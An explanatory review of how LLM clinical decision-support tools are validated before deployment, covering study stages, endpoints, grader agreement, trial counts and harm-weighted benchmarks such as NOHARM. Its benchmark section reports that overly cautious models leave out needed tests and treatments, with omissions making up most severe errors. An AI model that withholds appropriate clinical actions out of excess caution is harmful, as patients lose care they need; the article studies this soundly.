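# Clinical validation of large language model tools before deployment: study designs, endpoints and the gap between accuracy and action

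## What clinical validation of a language model tool means

Clinical validation is evidence that a medical tool does what its makers claim, for the intended users and patients and in the intended setting. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to what a user types. An LLM tool is the product that a developer builds around such a model. It includes the model, the developer's standing instructions to it (the prompt), any connections to medical journals or patient records, and the screen on which a clinician reads the answer. Many LLM tools for clinicians are decision support, meaning software that gives advice the clinician can accept or reject.

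Developers usually first test whether a tool's answers are correct. Correct answers do not guarantee better care, because a clinician still has to read them and act on them, and the action has to suit the patient.

### An example consultation

Suppose a nurse practitioner sees a 70-year-old woman with pain on urination and judges that she has a bladder infection. The woman takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The nurse practitioner types the patient's age, symptoms and warfarin use into an LLM tool and asks which antibiotic to prescribe. Within seconds, the tool produces a few paragraphs with references. It recommends nitrofurantoin for five days if the patient's kidneys work well enough, and warns against a common alternative, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because that drug strengthens warfarin's effect and can lead to bleeding.

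A specialist would probably mark that answer correct. But nitrofurantoin is a bad choice for the woman if her last blood test showed poor kidney function. If the nurse practitioner neither typed in that result nor looked it up, the software could include it in the answer only with access to her record.

Accuracy is how often a tool's output agrees with a reference answer, such as the verdict of a panel of specialists. Actionability is the degree to which an output leads its user to the right action for the patient in a given setting. The antibiotic answer is accurate, but it is not very actionable in this clinic. An answer that began with an instruction to check the kidney test, and then gave the right drug for each result, would have been about as accurate and much more useful.

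How much evidence a tool needs depends on its role. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical uses into four levels. At the first level, a tool only informs, for example by explaining what an MRI scan is. At the second, it extracts or summarizes information, such as the list of medicines in a discharge note. At the third, decision support, it makes a recommendation about a particular patient, such as whether an MRI is appropriate. At the fourth, it drafts the order and queues it for a clinician's signature. Ye and colleagues argue that each level inherits the unsolved problems of the levels below, so a decision support tool can fail by inventing a fact as well as by reasoning poorly.

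### Why free text is harder to test than a risk score

Hospitals have long used simpler prediction software. A typical sepsis alert uses a patient's vital signs and blood results to calculate a single number, the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The same data normally give the same number. Researchers can run the software on old records, set a threshold, and count how many patients with and without sepsis scored above it. This test is fairly simple, but Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the report of a meeting convened by the medical journal JAMA, cite a sepsis alert that spread without prior peer-reviewed evaluation and had high rates of missed cases and false alarms.

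Free text is poorly suited to that kind of counting. Several differently worded answers to the antibiotic question may all be acceptable, and a single answer can contain five true statements and one dangerous one. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaknesses of automatic scoring methods. Methods that count the short word sequences an answer shares with a reference text may penalize a correct answer for using different words. Methods that compare meaning handle paraphrase better but can miss a negation or a number, so they might score "safe with warfarin" and "not safe with warfarin" as close matches. Review by human experts within a clinical workflow remains the gold standard, but it is hard to do on a large scale and the experts may disagree. Researchers therefore often let another LLM grade the answers,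 and they check a sample of its grades against human ones.

An LLM can also give different answers to the same question, because it produces text a word or part of a word at a time and usually chooses among the likely continuations partly at random. Rewording the question, earlier messages in the same session or an update to the model can change the answer too. McKinney and colleagues suggest running each case several times, keeping cases in separate sessions and fixing the settings that control randomness.

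They also suggest that evaluators test a locked model version. For an LLM tool, this means a fixed combination of model, prompt and settings, and a study's result applies only to that combination. The number of runs matters especially for safety. If the warning about kidney function appears in nine runs out of ten, a study that runs the question once will most likely not reveal that the tool sometimes omits it.

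### Terms used in validation studies

An endpoint is the measurement researchers use to judge whether the tool worked, and ideally they fix it before the study begins. A process endpoint measures what clinicians did. In the antibiotic example, it could be the share of patients on warfarin who received a suitable drug. A patient outcome measures what happened to patients, such as recovery, hospital admission or death. McKinney and colleagues describe a tension between the two. Researchers can trace a change in prescribing to the tool fairly directly, while death rates matter more but depend on many other things.

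Many studies use accuracy as an endpoint, but high accuracy can be misleading. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition that appears in only 5% of clinical notes. A model that always answers "negative" would be 95% accurate but miss every case.

A prepared case, which many papers call a vignette, is a written or acted patient case that researchers use instead of live care. Researchers can give many clinicians the same case, and a bad decision harms no real patient.

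Randomization uses chance to decide which patients or clinicians get the tool. The rest form the control arm, which usually continues with ordinary care. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything except the tool, so if their results differ by more than luck would explain, the tool is probably the cause. Without randomization, the most enthusiastic or skilled clinicians might be the ones who choose to use the tool, and their patients might have done better anyway.

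Blinding means keeping people unaware of which study arm or tool produced a result, so that their expectations don't bias their judgment. Clinicians almost always know when they are reading an LLM's advice, so blinding in this field mostly applies to the people who grade the results. JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals, described a comparison of AI models in which researchers collected 100 real clinical questions from physicians. Three blinded physicians from a pool of 12 then judged each response for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety.

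A confidence interval is a range around a result that shows how uncertain the result is. If a tool answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 83% to 94%. If it answers 900 of 1,000 correctly, the interval narrows to between 88% and 92%. Formally, if researchers repeated the study many times in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for chance, so a test built on unrealistic questions can have a very narrow interval and still be a poor predictor of how the tool will perform in the clinic.

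### The stages of validation

McKinney and colleagues describe frameworks that rank types of evidence, starting with tests on stored data, followed by silent running and then randomized comparison with routine care. In silent running, the tool processes live cases but its output is hidden from the care team. Adding studies of clinicians, supervised use and later monitoring brings the sequence to six stages.

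| Stage | Question it answers | What it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy tests on stored questions or records | Are the tool's answers right? | Whether clinicians would act on them |
| Clinicians working on prepared cases | Do clinicians decide better with the tool than without it? | Whether they would do so with real patients on a busy day |
| Silent running | Are the answers still right on live, incomplete data? | How the advice would change care, since the care team does not see it |
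| First supervised use with real patients | Can clinicians use the tool safely, and does it fit their work? | Whether patients do better than they would have without it |
| Randomized trial | Does the tool change care or patient outcomes? | Whether the result holds in other settings or for later versions |
| Monitoring after deployment | Does the tool go on working as expected? | Whether the tool caused a change, if there is no control arm |

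The stages run in order of increasing risk to patients. The output does not affect anyone's care in the first three, so a wrong answer cannot harm a patient until supervised use.

Each stage can also expose faults that the one before it could not. An accuracy test might show that a tool recommends the wrong antibiotic. A study of clinicians might show that they stop reading before the sentence about kidney function, and running the tool silently might show that many patients have no recent kidney test on record. Angus and colleagues argue that the intervention being tested is the software together with its screen design and user training, and that a poor screen or a lack of training can considerably weaken a tool whose underlying model is good. They add that accuracy on past data does not necessarily indicate how a tool will influence decisions in practice.

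### Why a tool can reach clinics without a trial

Before a company can sell a new drug, it normally has to show a regulator, with trials in patients, that the drug works and is acceptably safe. Many LLM tools face no such requirement. In 2016, the US Congress excluded certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Even when the FDA clears a device, it does not necessarily ask for proof that the device improves patient outcomes.

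Where the law does not require a trial, it is unclear who should run one. Angus and colleagues expect developers of exempt tools to test the benefits they advertise, but those may not include any effect on health. Hospitals have a reason to check the tools they buy, but many lack the money or expertise. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

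Cost is another obstacle, since collecting good data on outcomes can cost more than developing the tool did, according to Angus and colleagues. A conventional randomized trial tests one or two interventions in one setting, but an LLM tool may answer questions on any branch of medicine and might need several trials to cover its reasonable uses. New tools also appear faster than trials can finish. For these reasons, few AI tools of any kind have been through a randomized trial. The same obstacles are as much a reason to make trials cheaper as to do without them, and Angus and colleagues point to trials that run inside the electronic health record. They also note that insurers and other industries routinely run quick randomized comparisons of their digital products, which health systems rarely do.

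Some tools do not go through a hospital's purchasing process. OpenEvidence, a US service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, is free and makes its money from drug and device advertising. Clinicians can sign up with only the identification number that the federal government issues to licensed providers, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), which drew on an NBC News story. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) took OpenEvidence's popularity as a sign that doctors often bypass the IT departments that would otherwise vet such software.

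### How many clinicians use LLM tools, and for what

The largest count so far comes from a study of OpenEvidence that Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in JAMA on October 15, 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* gives the main results. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 between January 2024 and June 2026. Over that period, about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners sent about 270 million queries. The researchers used an LLM to sort the queries by purpose. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% and diagnosis for 13.9%.

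*When the answer will be there* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), an essay on the study, reports that 556,200 of the clinicians were physicians and that those within ten years of graduation used the service most relative to their share of the workforce. OpenEvidence had earlier told NBC News that about 650,000 US physicians used it. The study's lower figure is safer because it covers verified clinicians over a stated period, although three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

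Surveys can cover more than one product, but they rely on physicians' self-reports. The American Medical Association questioned 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of the 1,342 who answered the question on use, 72% had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share in 2024. AI was used by 28% for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and by 17% for help with diagnosis. Some of these applications may not be LLM tools. When asked what would help them adopt AI, 88% of physicians rated validation of its safety and efficacy as important.

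The JAMA study shows where evidence would be most useful, although it measured neither the accuracy of the answers nor their effect on patients. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' questions, more than twice the share for diagnosis. Clinicians also often asked about fields other than their own, where a wrong answer is harder to spot. The share of such questions ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties and was highest in emergency medicine. Jeannot (2026) observes in *OpenEvidence* that most published evaluations concern diagnosis and examination questions, so the reliability of these tools for choosing a treatment or a dose is largely unknown.

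## How often such validation has been done

Researchers have tested LLMs on medical tasks thousands of times, but randomized trials with real patients are rare. The largest count, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025, about three a day.

Of the 4,609 studies, 1,857 (40.3%) used simulated scenarios, 1,704 (37.0%) used exam-style tasks, and 1,048 (22.7%) used real patient data. Nineteen of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomized trials, which is 1.8% of that group and 0.4% of all the studies.

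Many of the studies were also small, and at least a quarter had a sample size below 30. If a tool answers 27 of 30 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 74% to 97%, so the tool could be poor or excellent. Small samples are even worse at revealing rare errors. If one answer in 50 contains a dangerous mistake, there is a 55% chance that a test with 30 questions will include no such mistakes.

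Chen and colleagues also collected 1,046 direct comparisons between LLMs and people, and the LLM did better in 33% of them. Some of the rest may have been ties, so people did not necessarily win 67%. The LLMs' success rate depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the human competitors had. The overall 33% therefore depends on which tasks and opponents researchers happened to choose, and it is a poor guide to how an LLM would compare with an experienced physician in a clinic.

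### Real data, prospective, randomized, patient outcome

These four descriptions of a study are easy to confuse. A study of the antibiotic tool from the earlier example uses real data if researchers test the tool on the records of real patients with bladder infections, even if those records are ten years old. It is prospective if they plan it before collecting data as patients arrive, for instance by running the tool silently for the next three months. It is randomized if chance decides who gets the tool. It measures a patient outcome if it records whether the infection cleared or the patient bled.

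A study can be randomized without involving real patients, as when researchers randomly assign clinicians to work on prepared cases with or without the tool. A clinic can also measure a patient outcome without randomization, for example by comparing bleeding rates before and after it introduced the tool, though something else could have changed at the same time.

The 19 trials that Chen and colleagues counted were prospective and randomized and used real patient data, but their endpoints were not necessarily patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a Kenyan trial, meets the same three criteria and also has a patient outcome as its main endpoint, treatment failure within 14 days. It appeared after the period the review covered.

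*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three (0.2%) had a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. Most medical AI devices are not LLM tools, so these percentages do not carry over to LLM tools. They do show that a prospective trial often measures something other than patients' health.

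### Errors from sorting papers with an LLM

Chen and colleagues used an LLM to help with their review because sorting so many papers by hand would have been very difficult. In such work, researchers typically give the model a text and a list of categories, and it returns a label. They can check a sample of the labels against human ones, as with LLM grading of answers.

Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to sort 5,828 records from ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest international register of clinical trials, for about $75. Two people independently labelled a sample of 100 records, and a third settled their differences. The model's labels differed from the human labels on 30 of the 100.

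Only two of those disagreements were about whether a study used AI at all, while 23 were about whether anyone interacted with the AI and five were about who did. Many records described these interactions vaguely, and the human sorters sometimes abstained too. An LLM is therefore fairly reliable for a broad question with a clear answer, but much less reliable for details the text leaves unclear.

Much of the disagreement did not show in the totals. The model and the people each put 34 records in the category "no human-AI interaction", but they agreed on only 22 of them. Errors in opposite directions canceled out, so a correct total is weak evidence that the individual labels are right.

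Consistent answers are also weak evidence of accuracy. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* tested how well LLMs could judge whether trial reports contained the details a standard checklist requires. The best model was 84% accurate. Another model gave identical results in three runs, but it could have made the same mistakes each time.

Sorting errors matter most for small categories. If an LLM wrongly labeled just 1% of the other 4,590 studies in the *Nature Medicine* review as randomized trials, it would add 46 false trials to the 19 real ones. If it missed five real trials, the count would be about a fifth too low. Reviewers can remove the false trials by reading every paper labeled as a trial, but to find the missed ones they must search thousands of rejected papers. The same few errors would hardly change the 22.7% share of studies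 that used real patient data. That figure is more vulnerable to a systematic error, such as classifying realistic written cases as real ones.

### Why 5% and 22.7% do not make a trend

An earlier JAMA review by Bedi and colleagues covered studies found in a search that ended in February 2024. Only 5% of its 519 studies used real patient care data, according to *Large language models in healthcare quality management*. The share appears to have risen more than fourfold in 19 months, to the later figure of 22.7%.

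But the two reviews overlap, because the later one starts in January 2022 and includes papers from the period that Bedi and colleagues had already searched. If both reviews had used the same rules, and all 519 earlier studies were among the 4,609, the share among the remaining studies would have to be about 25% to produce the overall 22.7%. A difference in definitions is at least as plausible as such a sudden jump. "Patient care data" might mean only records from routine care, while "real-world patient data" could also include a published case report or a public collection of medical images.

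Differences in the searches can matter just as much. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, found 187 studies of LLMs in eye medicine, where Bedi and colleagues had found 36. The search date probably explains the increase better than the additional engineering database to which Zhang and colleagues attribute it. They searched until November 2024, and 143 of their studies were from that year and 44 from 2023.

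The ophthalmology review also shows how hard it is to identify real data. Two reviewers read the 187 papers and found that 45 (24.1%) used real patient data, 94 did not, and 48 did not describe their data well enough to tell. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 50%. In the *Nature Medicine* review, the three categories add up to 4,609, so every unclear paper ended up in one of them.

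Establishing a trend would require applying the same definition and search strategy to each year's papers. Until then, the two percentages support only the conclusion that most studies in both periods did not use real patient data.

Inside Precision Medicine reported that 95.4% of the studies reviewed by Bedi and colleagues used accuracy as the primary dimension of evaluation, while 4.6% considered deployment and 1.2% examined calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). Some of the 95.4% must also have assessed fairness, bias or toxicity, because 15.8% of all the studies did, and the two groups together exceed 100%. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* is therefore wrong to describe the 95.4% as studies that looked exclusively at accuracy.

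### Counts from single specialties

Of the 187 ophthalmology studies, 176 measured accuracy and 63 compared the LLM with ophthalmologists. Only four (2.1%) took place in real clinical settings, and none was a randomized trial. Images are central to eye care, yet only 19 studies included any. In 165 studies, the researchers tested an existing model without modification, for example by typing questions into ChatGPT's website, so they evaluated the model rather than a tool built on it.

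Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 28 evaluations of diagnosis and found an average accuracy of 59.4%, but the individual results varied so widely that the average described almost no particular clinical situation. GPT-3.5 scored higher than its successor GPT-4, at 64.9% against 55.9%, probably because one study gave 422 unusually difficult cases to GPT-4 alone. More studies of this kind would narrow the confidence interval, but the average would still have little practical meaning.

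Studies in orthopedic surgery also rely mostly on prepared questions. *Systematic Review on Large Language Models in Orthopaedic Surgery* covered 60 studies, all of which included ChatGPT. Of these, 31 assessed accuracy on standardized questions, mostly from training or board examinations, and another 22 assessed free-text answers to common patient questions or clinical scenarios.

### Published and registered trials

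*Reporting Completeness of Clinical Trials Evaluating Large Language Model Interventions in Medicine*, by Chen, Blayne and colleagues, found 68 trial reports in a search on December 6, 2025, many more than the 19 the first team counted. The search also found 15 protocols (published plans for trials) and 378 registrations (entries in public registers).

The search that found 68 reports ended later than the *Nature Medicine* review's search and was not restricted to randomized trials with real patient data. Most of the reports described small, single-site randomized studies, and the tools mainly provided patient education or recommendations on managing a condition. The two counts are compatible, but neither gives the number of trials that have tested whether decision support improves patients' health.

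A narrow search can produce a far lower number. In *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) looked for LLM tools in live use up to April 2025 and found four studies in all of medicine, while the ophthalmology review had found four in its own field five months earlier. Their search required a phrase such as "observational study" or "implementation study" but did not offer "randomized trial" as an alternative, so it could easily have missed relevant work. One of the four studies they found was nonetheless a randomized trial, which assigned 2,164 outpatients to a nurse alone or a nurse with an LLM chatbot. According to Artsi and colleagues, measures of workflow and user experience were common, but clinical outcomes were rare.

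The count can also depend on how "LLM" is defined. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* lists 19 published AI trials and classes eight as using LLMs. Only ten of the 19 appeared in 2023 or 2024, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Unless at least eight of those ten tested an LLM, the paper's count must include older language software.

Researchers normally register a trial before they publish its results, so registers give an idea of which results are coming. Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models in medicine*, identified 27 LLM trials, 22 of them ongoing. *Large Language Models in Medical Diagnostics* counted 23 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov in March 2025, none of which had reported results. *Topics and Characteristics of Registered Studies on LLMs* (2025) found 94 LLM studies on the same register. The table also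 lists later and broader counts.

| Source | Date | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | Published November 2024 | LLM trials in health care | 27 (5 published, 22 ongoing) |
| *Large Language Models in Medical Diagnostics* | Search in March 2025 | LLM trials on ClinicalTrials.gov | 23 |
| *Topics and Characteristics of Registered Studies on LLMs* | Published October 2025 | LLM studies on ClinicalTrials.gov | 94 |
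| Chen, Blayne and colleagues | Search in December 2025 | LLM trial registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov and the World Health Organization's search portal | 378 |
| Woolley and colleagues | Search in April 2026 | Records on ClinicalTrials.gov matching terms for any kind of AI | 5,828 |

The number of LLM trials is clearly growing, but more slowly than the table suggests. Part of the rise from 94 to 378 comes from adding the World Health Organization's portal, which gathers records from many national registers. The figure of 5,828 is for all AI, not just LLMs, and GPT-5.5 judged that 958 of those records did not involve AI. Nearly half of the 5,828 were observational studies, in which researchers do not assign anyone to a treatment or tool.

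It is also unclear how many of the registered trials will address the decisions clinicians most often consult LLM tools about. *Topics and Characteristics of Registered Studies on LLMs* found that "treatment" was relatively rare as a study's main purpose and "health services research" relatively common, yet treatment and management made up a third of physicians' questions in the OpenEvidence study. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because a trial of software that advises on prescriptions could reasonably be classed as health services research, and clinical recommendations were among the registered studies' most common topics.

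Few randomized trials have been completed, even in fields where several are under way. For digestive diseases, KeAi's *Clinical trials on AI language model use in digestive healthcare* (2026) reports 14 randomized trials worldwide, four published and ten ongoing. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, a review with a search up to May 2026, covered LLMs that developers had trained further on medical material or connected to searchable documents. Most of the studies it included concerned model development or benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and many used simulated or specially selected cases.

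Published trials often leave out details that a hospital would need. Chen, Blayne and colleagues found that the trial reports they checked contained, on average, 46% of the items in CONSORT, the general reporting guideline for randomized trials, and 40% of those in TRIPOD-LLM, which is specific to language models. Many did not properly identify the model version or settings, so a hospital cannot tell whether the product on sale is the locked version that the researchers tested. Reports of harms were also often incomplete, and when a report mentions no injuries, the researchers may not have looked for them systematically.

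## Accuracy tests and what is lost between answer and action

An accuracy test can cheaply and safely show that a tool is poor, but a good score is harder to interpret. In one large experiment, LLMs working alone named a relevant illness in about 95% of cases, but fewer than 35% of the people who consulted them named one.

### Choosing the test cases

A hospital's own patient records are a better test of the antibiotic tool from the earlier example than textbook questions. Textbook cases tend to be typical and complete, while real patients often have vague symptoms, several illnesses at once or no recent blood test. McKinney and colleagues suggest using consecutive cases, such as every patient who came in with a suspected bladder infection in March, because these include the unclear ones. They also advise reporting results separately by age, sex, race and ethnicity, since a good average can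 hide poor performance in one group. A tool tuned at one hospital may fit that hospital's patients and practices too closely, so it also needs testing at other sites.

Where patient records are incomplete or hard to share, clinicians can also write local cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLMs with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases drawn at random from a pool of 5,107. Blinded panels of physicians rated each answer on 11 criteria, including accuracy, safety and suitability for the local setting. An answer could score well on accuracy but badly on suitability if it called for a scan that no nearby clinic offers.

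Researchers who take cases from records have to cut them off at the right moment. McKinney and colleagues warn of temporal leakage, in which a test case contains information from later in the patient's care. A case for a sepsis tool gives away the diagnosis if it mentions that the patient received antibiotics. For the bladder infection, the researchers would have to remove a urine culture result that arrived two days after the visit.

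An accuracy score can be too high because the model saw the test cases in training, a problem known as contamination. Developers often don't disclose their training material, and published case reports and public question sets are the most likely to be in it. Private records are much safer, as long as the developer doesn't keep them after the test. Researchers can also use cases more recent than the model's training data. Another option is to change details that shouldn't matter, such as the patient's occupation. If accuracy then falls sharply, the model may have memorized the original cases.

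### Reference answers and graders

The quickest source of reference answers is the diagnosis codes in patients' charts, but these can be wrong, and they record what a clinician decided, which may not have been best for the patient. A stronger standard comes from several clinicians who judge each case independently before seeing the tool's output. If they disagree, as when three specialists choose three different antibiotics, the test should probably accept more than one answer.

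Graders then have to decide whether each free-text answer matches the reference, and a study should report how well they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two physicians each label 90% of a tool's answers safe, and they agree on 90 answers out of 100. Two people who handed out those labels at random would already agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

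kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so these two physicians agree much less than the 90% suggests.

Studies that use LLM graders should also report how well those graders agree with physicians. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes a jury of several LLMs to grade medical answers for harm. A jury can reduce the effect of one model's quirks, but models that share a bias will also agree with each other, so agreement within the jury cannot replace a comparison with physicians.

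### Weighing errors by the harm they could do

A plain accuracy score could count a missed heart attack and an unnecessary vitamin test as one error each. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test that accounts for this difference. They selected 100 cases across ten specialties from 16,399 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which primary care physicians asked specialists for advice about a patient. Eight LLMs suggested good and bad actions for each case. The researchers condensed the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 options, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular drug.

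Three physicians from a panel of 29 independently rated whether each option was appropriate and how much harm could result if a clinician took an inappropriate action (an error of commission) or left out an appropriate one (an error of omission). An error counted as severe only if all three rated it severe.

Wu and colleagues ran 31 LLMs on the cases, ten times with each of two prompts. The best model made at least one potentially severe error in about 9% of cases, and the worst in 22%. Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors but only 50.2% of all harmful errors, although the paper's abstract gives the higher figure for errors in general. The test's design explains part of the 76.6%, because a program that picked options at random made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission. Even so, graders who check only the statements in an answer would miss most of the severe errors.

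The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser that always offered reassurance and recommended no tests or treatment. It made a severe error in about 29% of cases, a higher share than any LLM. However, the two worst LLMs made more severe errors in total, about 40 each across the 100 cases, compared with 29 for the adviser.

The main safety score combines errors of different severity. Each mild, moderate or severe error adds a fixed number of penalty points, and the total for a case cannot exceed the penalty for one severe error:

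case safety = 1 − (penalty points, up to the severe penalty) / (severe penalty)

If the penalties for mild, moderate and severe errors were 1, 3 and 9, for example, a case with one mild and two moderate errors would score 1 − 7/9, or about 22%. A single severe error would bring the score to zero, and further errors would not lower it. The models' average scores ranged from 46.1% to 69.5%. On a separate measure, the most thorough model recommended every highly appropriate action in only 67.1% of cases.

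Ten internal medicine physicians worked on 30 of the cases using their usual reference sources but no AI. The best LLM scored 9.7 percentage points higher than they did on safety, while the physicians beat the weakest models by 19.2 points. However, the researchers picked the best model after seeing the results of all 31, so luck may have raised its score. The list of options may also have favored the LLMs, because eight LLMs, including some of those tested, had supplied the suggestions. The cases were questions that a generalist had decided to send to a specialist, so the result may not apply to routine visits.

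The raters considered only medical harm to the patient and ignored cost. This matters because LLMs tend to recommend more tests and referrals than treating physicians do, according to earlier research summarized in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026). That paper also cites a prospective primary care study in which physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than a conversational AI's.

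### Can other benchmarks predict safety?

Wu and colleagues compared the models' safety scores with their results on existing benchmarks. Only two benchmarks had a statistically significant correlation with safety. These were GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, at 0.61, and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, at 0.64. Each accounts for only about 40% of the variation in safety, based on the square of its correlation. The estimates are also imprecise. Even if all 31 models had scores, the 95% confidence interval around 0.61 would run from about 0.33 to 0.79.

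Scores on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, had no significant correlation with safety but did correlate with restraint, the tendency to avoid actions of doubtful value, at 0.51. More restraint did not always mean more safety, because very cautious models left out too much. Prompting GPT-5 to be less restrained raised its safety score, but a similar change lowered the score of the less cautious Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer who adds "avoid harm" to a tool's prompt therefore has to test the effect, since the instruction could cause more omissions.

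A revised version of NOHARM, published in July 2026, included 1,000 modified versions of the original cases to test whether models stay consistent when the presentation changes. According to *No-Harm-Jury*, the revision covered 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Up to 24.6% of cases had potential for severe harm, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors.

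Two companies have used the results in their marketing. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that its tool ranked first, with potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases, against 37% for doing nothing. *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) reports that Doximity's tool scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and that specialized tools generally beat general-purpose models. Neither company ran the study, which makes the rankings more credible than a vendor's own test. But figures from the two versions of NOHARM are not directly comparable, since even the rate for doing nothing rose from about 29% to 37%.

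*IatroBench* (2026), another test that scores the two kinds of harm separately, also found omissions to be the larger problem. Average harm from omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 points across six models, while harm from commission was below 0.5 for four of them and at most 0.61. Anthropic's Opus graded the answers and also had the lowest omission score of the six. Opus may have been the best, but it could also have favored its own answers. *IatroBench* also reports scores from a second grader, Gemini Flash.

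### Scoring each stage of a case

Exam questions usually supply all the facts, while a clinician has to collect them. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) measured what difference this makes, using the hospital records of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain who had one of four conditions, such as appendicitis. Even when given all the information, models built on Meta's Llama 2 were 16 to 25 percentage points less accurate than four hospital doctors on a subset of 80 patients.

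The researchers then gave three of the models only the patient's history and let them request examinations, blood tests and scans. Accuracy fell by a further 11 to 13 points, partly because the models often gave a diagnosis before requesting the necessary tests. They also made many mistakes classifying blood results as below, within or above the normal range. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from sending the records to OpenAI or Google, so they could not test GPT-4. The scores are now out of date, but the design is still useful because it tests whether a model requests the information it needs.

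The accuracy of newer models still depends on the type of question. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a test on prenatal diagnosis, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had perfect scores on matching questions, but on questions about patient cases the best LLM was up to 25 points behind the chief physician.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 LLMs on 29 prepared cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolded in steps, and the models had to list the possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan treatment. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, but the models often failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis. They failed least often on the final diagnosis.

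The 80% figure overstates how poorly the models did, because they had to select every correct option from a list on these questions, and anything less than a perfect selection counted as a failure. A model that judged each option correctly 90% of the time would still fail 57% of questions with eight options. On average accuracy, a less strict measure, the models scored about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. That gap is still a substantial weakness, because a clinician is likely to want ideas early in a case, when the diagnosis is uncertain.

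Rao and colleagues also combined the stages into one score, which ranged from about 0.64 to 0.78. To reward balanced performance, they plotted each model's results on a chart with five axes and measured the area of the shape. But area grows with the square of the scores, so a model with 80% at every stage gets 0.64. Squaring explains much of why models differ more on this score than on accuracy. The score also ranked the models almost exactly as accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.98. The separate results for each stage are more informative.

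The researchers switched off optional reasoning modes and web search, so the study probably underestimates what clinicians would get from current products. However, the cases were public and may have been in the models' training data, which could have inflated their scores. Only one medical student graded each response, so agreement between graders could not be measured.

### Changing a judgment as evidence arrives

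Most tests query the tool once per patient, but a clinician may consult it repeatedly as the patient's condition changes. The tool's earlier answers can then affect its later ones. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, studied this with the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At several points in each patient's stay, a model estimated the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, once from the current data alone and once with its previous estimate also provided.

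Showing the model the previous estimate made its new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. To isolate the effect, the researchers kept the patient's current data the same and made up the earlier estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by an average of 26 percentage points. Strong signs of deterioration also raised the model's estimate by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by only 26. This was partly because some estimates had little room to fall, but a smaller imbalance remained after the researchers allowed for this. Instructing the model to consider the new evidence first did not solve the problem.

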